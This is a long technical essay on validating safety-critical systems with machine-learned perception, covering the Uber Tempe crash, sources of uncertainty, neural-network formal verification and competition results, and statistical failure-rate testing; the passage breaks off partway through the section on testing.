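# Validating cognitive systems whose machine-learning components cannot be accurately predicted

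## Why learned components make a system hard to validate

A cognitive system is a technical system that perceives its surroundings, keeps a model of them, and uses the model to decide and act. Self-driving cars are a familiar example, and *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) also includes surgical robots, flexible production plants and smart power grids. Engineers describe such a system as a loop. Sensors collect data, and a perception stage turns the data into a model of the situation (for a car, the position, outline and motion of nearby objects). A planning stage then picks an action, and the machine carries it out, which changes what the sensors detect next.

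In many of these systems, the perception stage is a learned component, meaning that engineers fitted its behaviour to data instead of programming it. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or even billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of labelled examples, such as photographs in which people have marked the pedestrians. This works well for tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, but it leaves engineers responsible for behaviour that they did not write and cannot fully describe.

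Before such a system goes into use, somebody has to show that it is fit for its purpose, a job engineers divide into verification and validation. Verification means showing that a system or component meets its stated specification. Validation means showing that the system does what is needed in its real setting, including that the specification was the right one. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the difference as whether the engineers built the system correctly and whether they built the right system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate. Validation cannot be perfectly accurate because it compares a written specification with real-world needs.

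### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the collision without reporting any sensor fault. The problem was how the software interpreted what the sensors detected.

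| Seconds before impact | Label given to the victim | Path the software predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar, from here on) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle, unchanged | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
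| 2.5 | bicycle, unchanged | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle in a lane will probably follow the lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its history. An object newly labelled "other" had neither a history nor a goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each relabelling therefore erased several seconds of steady sideways movement, the only evidence that would have revealed her path.

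The NTSB's timeline shows that when a label persisted for a moment, the software formed the wrong trajectory for her, parallel to the car, because vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally travel that way. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Bloomfield and Rushby give a slightly different account, in which the tracker never established a trajectory for her.

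The predicted path became correct only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her without braking harder than the design allowed. The software then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had built in that delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for something that was not there. Unreliable perception had therefore produced the wrong path and, because the designers knew they could not fully trust it, had also led them to delay emergency braking.

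The classifier was only partly to blame. The rule that discarded the history and the omission of jaywalkers were ordinary design decisions. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one and switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance system during automated driving. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Fortune (2019) reported that the Uber unit had neither a standalone safety division nor a formal safety plan.

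Much of the software did what its design prescribed. An engineer who checked the braking logic against its specification would have found it correct, because the specification called for the pause. Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history when a label changes. According to Fortune, the company told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That may well be true, but the claim covers one scene whose details Uber already knew, and learned components are hard to validate because of the scenes nobody has listed yet. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers now use better methods of combining sensors, and that nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

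### What exactly nobody can predict

Once engineers freeze a trained neural network's weights, the network is a fixed function. Anyone who has the weights can compute its output for any input and will get the same answer every time, apart from rounding and similar numerical details. Neural networks are therefore not literally unpredictable, though people often call them that.

Nobody can state in advance how the network will behave on every input it has not yet seen, because there are far too many to try. Even for greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, there are 256^784 possible images, roughly a 1 followed by 1,888 zeros, and a car combines data from several cameras, lidar and radar many times a second.

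Ordinary software also has an enormous input space, but its code is a compact description of its behaviour. A line of code that applies the brakes whenever the distance falls below some threshold covers an unlimited number of situations, and an engineer can read it and reason about all of them. By contrast, a neural network's behaviour on any input depends on all its weights together, and no single weight has a meaning that an engineer could check. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the working hope that if a component is right on its training examples, it will be right on all similar ones, but they add that no strong method guarantees this. They acknowledge progress in tying learned concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but judge it still some way from the understanding that assurance needs.

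Training also adds some uncertainty. The search for good weights involves chance, and as Rueß and Burton note, the trained network may give wrong answers even on inputs from its training set. If the system keeps learning after release, its output for the same input may change over time.

One can write down the claim that an engineer would like to establish, at least in outline. Rueß and Burton take an automatic emergency brake, call it EB, and a set S of situations known to be safe, the safety envelope. The brake is safe if

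EB(S) ⊆ S,

which means that a manoeuvre starting from a situation inside the envelope always ends inside it. For the mechanics of braking this is a demanding but familiar kind of problem. But S is a set of real situations, with real cars and cyclists at real distances, and the brake acts on the situation as the perception stage reports it. A proof about the braking carries over to the road only as far as the perception is right.

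### What conventional validation takes for granted

Safety engineers have long followed the V-model, which the National Academies describe as running from requirements down through specification and design to the finished system, then back up through testing and acceptance. For systems whose failure could kill many people, tests alone cannot show that the failure rate is as low as society demands, so engineers also examine the system's internals. Bloomfield and Rushby say engineers must show that the specification captures the requirements, that the implementation matches the specification, and that any part of the implementation not derived from a requirement does no harm. This reasoning relies on assumptions about software that engineers rarely state because they are mostly true of hand-written code.

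The most basic assumption is that a written specification exists. For a learned component, the National Academies observe, a set of training examples takes its place. A collection of photographs contains some pedestrians but does not define what a pedestrian is, and since nobody can collect every combination of inputs, the specification stays incomplete however large the collection grows. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness. The right response to an input between two training examples should lie between their labels, and the network should produce that response, but neither is certain.

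A network may also learn a rule from its examples that nobody intended. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. That rule fit the examples, because snow did appear with the bears. The labels also contain mistakes, because human annotators leave out boxes or draw them badly. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the general problem, which is the difference between the function that people intend and the one they manage to specify. It traces the gap to the complexity of the environment and of the system, and to the transfer of decisions from people who understand the context to machines that do not. Several groups have tried to close the gap for perception by writing proper requirements, with mixed success.

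Conventional practice also assumes that a reviewer can read the implementation. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls for software inspections and code coverage measurements. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), which draws on a literature review and six workshops with automotive specialists in Sweden, concludes that the standard largely goes against the nature of deep neural networks. A modern network, the paper notes, may have hundreds of millions of weights. Reviewers cannot inspect these weights in the way they inspect code.

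Code coverage records which statements and branches of a program the tests have executed. It can still be measured for a learned component, but it is much less informative. In hand-written code, programmers put different cases in different branches, so a branch that never ran is a case that nobody tested. A typical image classifier runs the same short routine for every input, multiplying, adding and applying a simple fixed function in each layer. How it distinguishes one case from another depends on its weights rather than on which code runs. A single photograph of an empty road will therefore execute nearly all of the code, while showing the tester almost nothing about how the classifier handles pedestrians.

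Testers often check one representative value and trust its neighbours, a practice that adversarial examples show can fail badly for a neural network. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change the network's output. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the alteration can be invisible to a person and still make an image classifier produce a drastically wrong label. Researchers have built masks that cause errors when laid over any image a given classifier receives, and small stickers that make a classifier misread a real traffic sign. Defences have improved, but the National Academies found that researchers had not raised accuracy under attack much above 70 percent on RobustBench, an established benchmark for such attacks.

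It is less clear how much adversarial examples matter for a car in ordinary traffic. Someone has to search for them, whereas mud on a camera lens isn't chosen to cause an error, so they are poor evidence of how often a network will fail on a normal day. They do show that one correct output doesn't imply correct outputs for similar inputs, an inference that testers of ordinary software rely on all the time. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the property people want is accurate perception, and a network that gives consistent outputs for similar inputs can still be consistently wrong.

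The remaining assumption is that developers can tell which parts of a system a change will affect. When a programmer fixes a fault in one module, colleagues can usually work out which other parts depend on it and retest those. When a developer adds examples and retrains a network to recognise people pushing bicycles, the training also adjusts weights that help determine its output on trucks, shadows and road signs. Test results for the old version are then only weak evidence about the new one, so the developer also has to retest behaviour that the change was not meant to affect.

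### Kinds of uncertainty

Engineers have adopted the statistical distinction between two kinds of uncertainty because each has a different remedy. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. For example, an image of a distant shape in fog may not contain enough information to tell a cyclist from a post. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. A network may have been trained on too few pictures of cyclists with trailers, and more of them would help. The National Academies suggest plotting accuracy against the amount of training data as a rough check for epistemic uncertainty. If the curve is still climbing, some of the error is epistemic.

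The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the definitions imply, because it depends on the sensors and their position. Uncertainty that no amount of data can remove for one camera may disappear with a better camera, or when the car slows down and gets closer. Some uncertainty remains after every improvement, since no camera on the vehicle can see around a corner.

For practical work Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, uses a different division, which he had worked out with Anna Maria Vollmer. It asks where in the use of a model the uncertainty enters, and it has three layers, like an onion:

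- **Model fit** is the error that the model makes even under good conditions. A traffic-sign recogniser will misread some small share of clear, well-lit German signs, and a test set gives an estimate of how large that share is.
- **Data quality** covers the additional uncertainty from poor inputs. The same recogniser will do worse when the picture is dark, blurred or low in resolution.
- **Scope compliance** concerns whether the model is working inside the setting for which its developers built and tested it. Take the German recogniser to the United States, and the tests on German signs no longer support any statistical guarantee.

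The three layers do not correspond exactly to the statisticians' pair. Model fit alone contains some of each, since part of a model's error shrinks as data accumulate and part does not. The division is useful because an engineer can respond to each layer differently, by testing the model more, monitoring the quality of the inputs, or checking where the machine is. It also shows how much the usual accuracy figure depends on the test data. If a supplier says a component is 99 percent accurate, that figure holds for the mix of image quality in the test set and the setting the set came from.

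These uncertainties accumulate in a whole system. Rueß and Burton add uncertainty about the hazards themselves, about the boundaries of the safety envelope, and about whether a human operator can take over when the machine hands back control. They call the sources of uncertainty entangled. In the Tempe case, for example, an uncertain label led to a confident but wrong prediction because the next stage received the label without any indication of its uncertainty.

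### When use differs from the data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use. The National Academies trace it to three causes. The training data may omit some conditions, as when a network trained on stop signs in fair weather is used in harsh conditions. The developers may have trained the component on simulated scenes, which differ from real ones but are often necessary for rare and dangerous events. Or the same kinds of cases may occur in different proportions, as when a hospital serving rural patients installs a medical imaging system trained on patients from a university clinic.

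The effect of a change in the proportions of common and rare cases is easy to underestimate because the component itself has not changed. Suppose a network errs on 1 percent of common cases and 50 percent of a rare kind. If the rare kind makes up one case in a thousand, the overall error rate is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 50%, or about 1.05 percent, and the weakness hardly shows. If the same network is used where the rare kind makes up a tenth of the cases, the rate becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9 percent. Training usually aims at a low average error, so it tends to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones.

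Time alone can have a similar effect. Kläs notes that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. A test set can contain only past data, so he considers some drift unavoidable in the long run for most applications.

The operating domain (in full, the operational design domain) is the set of conditions, such as places, weather, traffic and tasks, in which a system is meant to work. The operational profile is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use. Uber's operating domain in Tempe consisted of routes that it had mapped beforehand, at speeds up to 45 mph, in most weather except heavy rain and snow, by day or night. The collision happened inside this domain, on a dry, lit road that Uber's test fleet had already driven about 50,000 times. A person on foot in the roadway was also within the domain, but was rare in the operational profile. About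 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound side of that road, while a one-day count later that year found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on the stretch near the crash, and the NTSB suspected that even this count was high because of a concert nearby. A great many uneventful trips can therefore provide little information about how a system will handle such an encounter.

Staying inside the domain is also a technical problem. A car can look up its position on a map, but it needs perception to detect fog. If a learned component does this, its errors lead to wrong decisions about whether the car should be driving at all.

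Even a perfect check would leave the problem of open worlds, the National Academies' term for settings where new things, such as a new type of vehicle or a new disease, keep appearing inside the operating domain. A list of requirements written beforehand will not include them. The committee recommends repeatedly detecting what is new, collecting data on it and retraining. This is sensible, but the validation problem returns with every update. Novelty may also go undetected, because networks tend to represent only the features that their training task required and may fail to distinguish a new object from familiar ones if it differs in some other respect. Engineers can test a novelty detector on new objects they have thought of, but before release they cannot test whether those objects resemble the ones they have not thought of.

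### Five answers

The problem is older than deep learning. Borg and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of ways to verify and validate neural networks for NASA applications, and a report for NASA's Langley Research Center on certifying adaptive systems, including flight controllers. Several research agendas followed between 2015 and 2017. Amodei and colleagues listed robustness to distribution shift as one of five problems in AI safety, Seshia and colleagues described five obstacles to formally verified AI, and Salay and colleagues examined how ISO 26262 would have to change for machine learning.

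This work has produced five approaches. Engineers can try to prove mathematically that the network's output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated set. They can treat the component as a black box and measure its failure rate per hour, mile or demand. They can add a guard, a separate component that checks the learned one during operation and can override it. They can have the system estimate its own uncertainty on each input and slow down or hand over control when the estimate is high. And they can write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim such as "this system is acceptably safe" to the evidence for it, with its assumptions stated so that critics can challenge them.

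## The case for proving what a network can do

Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, have a simple complaint about testing. A test checks one input, and a learned component in use will receive inputs that nobody tried. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small network that shows how badly a few good results can mislead. It takes two numbers and computes

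0.24·relu(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·relu(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·relu(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07,

where relu(z), short for rectified linear unit, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For the inputs 3 and 2 the network returns 3.049, for 4 and 9 it returns 9.026, and for 4 and 93 it returns 92.79. Anyone who saw only these results would conclude that it returns roughly the larger of its two inputs. For −3 and −5 it returns about 2.07, although the larger number is −3.

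Someone testing a system with two inputs will soon think of trying negative numbers, but nobody knows which values to try when there are thousands of inputs. A proof avoids this guessing because it covers every input in a stated region. Bollig argues that such proofs are possible in principle because a trained network, like a program, follows a precise sequence of instructions.

### Stating the problem

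Write f for the function that the network computes, X for a set of inputs, and ψ for a property that the output should have. The verification problem is to decide whether

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

A verifier is a program that tries to settle this. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, verifiers in practice search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks ψ. Showing that none exists proves the property, while finding one gives the engineers a concrete failure to study.

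Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. For an image x₀ that the network labels correctly, X is the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than some small amount ε, and ψ requires the label to stay the same. Proving this property guarantees the label only for images in X, so the network may still mislabel other images. Bollig concedes that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog.

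Engineers can prove more useful properties of a network when its inputs are few and have a physical meaning. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe each network as having five inputs for the state of the aircraft and five outputs, one per possible advisory. An engineer can describe a region such as "the other aircraft is far away and slow" with a few inequalities and ask which advisories the network can issue anywhere in it.

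### Bounding the output

The main technique is easiest to follow on a network small enough to work by hand. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, let the network compute

y = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂),

and suppose the requirement is y ≥ −0.5. Testing the four corners of the input square gives 0, 0, 1 and 2, which is encouraging but leaves infinitely many points untested.

Interval bound propagation replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], and relu leaves that range unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], which relu turns into [0, 1]. So y is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. For a layer of any size, let W⁺ hold the positive weights, W⁻ the negative weights and b the constants. If the inputs lie between l and u, the lower bound before the relu is W⁺l + W⁻u + b, and swapping l and u gives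 the upper bound.

The range [−1, 2] neither proves nor refutes that y ≥ −0.5. Reaching −1 would require x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 1, and no inputs in the square satisfy both. The range includes −1 because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, even though they depend on the same inputs.

A method named CROWN keeps that information by expressing each bound as a linear function of the original inputs. The bend in relu is the obstacle, so CROWN encloses it between straight lines. When z runs from −1 to 1, relu(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Putting x₁ − x₂ in place of z gives

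y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5, which is just enough to prove the requirement. A refinement called α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the result, but it cannot help here because the lower bound on y depends only on the upper line.

If the requirement had been y ≥ 0, the verifier would have had to split the problem at the bend. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the second relu passes its input through unchanged, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Where x₁ < x₂, the second relu gives 0, so y = x₁ + x₂. Both expressions stay between 0 and 2, so the true range is [0, 2] and both requirements hold. The verifier would also have had to simplify the algebra, because plain interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and would still give a lower bound of −1 in the region where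 x₁ ≥ x₂.

In branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds, splits the problem where they are too loose, and repeats this on each piece until it has settled every piece or run out of time. The bounding methods alone are sound, meaning that they never confirm a false property (leaving rounding aside), but incomplete, meaning that they sometimes return "unknown". Branch and bound is complete because it always reaches an answer given enough time. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, builds the splits into the bound calculation, which lets a graphics processor (GPU) handle thousands of pieces at once.

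### Why exact answers can take so long

Once a verifier has fixed every ReLU in a network as on or off, the network is a linear function and the remaining problem is easy. The difficulty is the number of on-off combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Most cannot occur, and good bounds quickly rule out many others, but no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case.

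There is a theoretical reason to doubt that anyone will find a fast method for verifying relu networks in general. The 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier for these networks, proved that the problem is NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The proof starts from the NP-complete problem 3-SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause of a logical formula true. Each clause has three parts, as in "a or not b or c".

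To translate a 3-SAT formula into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or not b or c" fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and relu(b − a − c) equals 1 then and 0 otherwise. Let the network's first output be 1 minus the sum of the corresponding terms for all clauses, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Because the inputs might also take values between 0 and 1, let the second output be the sum of relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) over all variables x. That expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere between. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT fast.

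The theorem is about the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to verify. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original verification runs on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Three tools also solved all 100 of that year's networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

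### A network inside a control loop

Each action a controller takes changes the situation in which it acts next. If s is the state of the machine, f(s) the action the network outputs and g the physics, the next state is g(s, f(s)). Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every state the machine could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. The system is safe over that period if none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states. If the set after one step lies inside the starting set, the machine can never leave the starting set. Rueß and Burton wrote this condition for their emergency brake.

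Loose bounds do much more damage here because they feed back into the next step. Suppose the next state is s + f(s) and the network computes the action f(s) = −s/2, so that each step halves the distance from zero. A machine that starts anywhere in [−1, 1] is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. But a verifier that tracks the state and the action as separate ranges adds an action in [−0.5, 0.5] to a state in [−1, 1] and gets a next state in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps the range has grown to about ±58, so the verifier cannot show that the controller is stable. Tools such as CORA and NNV therefore describe sets of states with geometric shapes (zonotopes and star sets) that preserve the dependence between quantities.

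ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verifying control systems, has a neural-network category for loops of this kind. In the 2026 report on that category, Sasaki describes it as complementary to VNN-COMP, the larger contest that Kaulen and colleagues report on, because VNN-COMP mostly covers networks outside any loop. Four tools took part in the category that year.

VNN-COMP does contain a few control problems whose proposers combined the whole control loop into one network. One set tests exactly the invariance described above, over the entire bounded state space, for control tasks with two to six state variables. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. It also solved all 80 problems in a set about the stability of a small flying drone. In that set, however, a trained network replaces the drone's physics so that the tools don't have to handle trigonometric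 functions. The proofs apply to that network, and someone would still have to show that a real drone behaves the same way.

### What the tools achieve in competition

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020 and is the best evidence of what verifiers can do, because the organisers run every tool themselves on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related problems form a benchmark. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

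Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. There were 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half the participants, and 9 extended ones. Kaulen and colleagues scored the regular track twice, because rounding errors had made it unclear when a counterexample was genuine. The exact check accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the property when the organisers run the network on it. The tolerant check also accepts one that misses by up to one millionth. The counts of wrong answers include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply it.

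| Tool | Score, exact check | Score, tolerant check | Wrong answers, exact | Wrong answers, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

The winner settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems. All but one of the remaining 124 came from three sets of image classifiers. The worst set was built on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and 71 of its 200 problems remained unsettled. The gap between tools was wide. On TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs, α,β-CROWN settled 175 of 200 problems, PyRAT 103 and CORA 5.

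Unlike the other tools in the table, SobolBox relies on testing, and its results are probably the most useful there for anyone choosing between testing and proof. It samples the input region, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports that the property holds if it finds no counterexample, an answer its developer describes as unsound. One benchmark contains 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers, including networks meant to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 647 of these problems. SobolBox found 215, and the organisers marked 403 of its answers as wrong under the tolerant check. These results show how often a search can miss counterexamples that exist, even for networks with only about 4,000 weights. A better-guided search would have found more, so the results don't measure testing at its best.

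The 2026 edition was larger, with 13 tools, 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN again came first, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second, and PyRAT came third. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

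### Scale

Formal verification can now handle larger networks, measured by number of weights, which weakens the usual criticism that it cannot handle networks of realistic size. The largest network in the 2025 contest was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems set on it. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. The two vision transformers in the contest have about 70,000 weights each, and the same tool settled only 125 of 200 problems on them. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than relu is, and the people who proposed these problems had also removed those that simpler methods could already solve.

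The size of the region X is a more serious limitation. For the vision transformers, the property allows each pixel value to change by at most 1/255 of its range, which is a single step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. In another benchmark, for a camera on an indoor robot, some proofs cover camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. Each proof holds for infinitely many images, but a person could not tell those images apart. No realistic number of such regions would cover the views a robot will see while crossing a room.

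When the regions are larger, verifiers often find a counterexample instead of a proof. One benchmark takes three traffic-sign classifiers with accuracies of 82 to 96 percent on German signs and allows pixel values to change by up to 15. In 2025 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 problems and proved the property for none. Those 43 results were correct, because the property was false in each case, but a developer who needs a proof in such a case has to train a different network.

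Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this lowers accuracy. The 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues includes classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One labels 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and for 66.0 percent a verifier could prove that the label stays correct under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. A network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255 labels 57.2 percent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 percent. Even for networks trained to be easy to verify, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts exceeded a limit of 1,000 seconds.

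Memory is another constraint, though engineers can ease it. A verifier has to store the network's weights and the coefficients of all its linear bounds, usually on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, whose weights alone take about 4 gigabytes. They split the work across two GPUs using two methods borrowed from the training of large models.

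The first method, tensor parallelism, divides both the calculation and the storage, and it cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But to avoid constant communication between the GPUs, it uses interval arithmetic for some intermediate bounds. For a shallow network, the results matched the ordinary calculation to within rounding error. For a network with six layers, they were still sound but off by more than 700, which made them useless. The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer just before use. It reproduced the ordinary bounds exactly and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. It was also used to complete a proof for a CIFAR-100 network with 19 convolutional layers.

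Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that once branching begins, the adjustable slopes the verifier stores for every ReLU take up more memory than the weights, and their methods do not divide the slopes among GPUs. The search also remains exponential when GPUs are added. If each additional split doubles the number of pieces, doubling the hardware allows one more split.

### Rounding and wrong proofs

A proof about a network may not hold when the network runs on a computer, because the mathematics above uses real numbers and computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and are rounded after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 100,000,000 from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders,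 so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

Floating-point rounding can undermine a proof in two places. The verifier computes its bounds in floating point, so rounding may push a bound slightly past its true value. The network on the vehicle also computes something slightly different from the function in the proof. The hand-worked example used whole-number weights, which a computer stores exactly. A weight such as 0.1 has no exact binary form, so a bound that exactly met its requirement might be computed as slightly above or below it. Kaulen and colleagues encountered this problem in 2025, when counterexamples that worked on one machine failed on another.

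How much rounding errors matter in practice depends on the proof's margin. Errors of a millionth are unlikely to invalidate a proof that an output stays 0.2 clear of its limit. However, branch and bound stops as soon as a bound passes the threshold, so many of its proofs have small margins. One remedy is to make the verifier round every bound in the safe direction. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point rounding on ordinary processors, but they make no such claim for GPUs, which the fastest tools rely on.

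The organisers tightened the rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy the stated conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, and acknowledge that the meaning of borderline cases depends on the software that runs the network.

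Ordinary bugs are at least as worrying as rounding. Nobody knows the right answer to most competition problems, so a wrong proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. One 2025 benchmark tested for such errors with 50 problems that each had a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof was almost certainly wrong. NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs and CORA 18, while α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. Under the exact check, NeuralSAT and CORA still earned points for their false proofs. Only the tolerant check penalised them, so the lower counts of wrong answers in the table understate the errors. NNV's 19 wrong answers, all on CIFAR-100, may have a different cause. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method whose guarantees are only probabilistic, and the contest has no separate category for such results.

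People can also make mistakes when they write the property down. Until 2026 the standard language for properties, VNN-LIB, had no precisely defined syntax. Each team wrote its own program to read it, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. The language also could not express a comparison between two runs of the same network, which an engineer needs in order to require, for example, that a higher input never produces a lower output. People who proposed benchmarks worked around these gaps by building parts of the property into the network, which made it harder to see what a proof had established. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows several networks in one property. Every regular benchmark in that year's contest came with a version in the new language.

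A more thorough remedy for bugs is to check each proof with a separate program, so that users don't have to trust the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues name as a longer-term goal that tools should output proofs in a form that allows this. Finding a proof takes a large, heavily optimised program, but the program that checks it can be much smaller, so people can read it. This is more pressing now that Vibecheck, a verifier written mostly by an AI system, ranks second in the world. The checker would also have to account for rounding, or it would confirm only that the proof holds for exact real-number arithmetic.

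## The case for measuring how often it fails

Engineers can also measure how often a network fails without writing formal properties or interpreting its weights. They run it on a random sample of the cases it will meet in use, count the failures, and calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. The number of tests does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, just as a pollster needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

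A proof holds for every input in a region, but that region may be very small. Random sampling tests a small fraction of the inputs across the whole operating domain, so it supports only a claim about how often the system fails. But a regulator or an insurer usually wants to know how often a car will crash, which sampling can estimate directly.

### The zero-failure rule

Let a component fail on a fraction p of the cases it meets, and let each test be an independent random draw from those cases. The component passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A bad component can therefore pass by luck, so the tester makes n large enough that this would happen at most 5 percent of the time:

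(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 tests without a failure. If the plan allows one failure, the tester needs about 47,400 tests.

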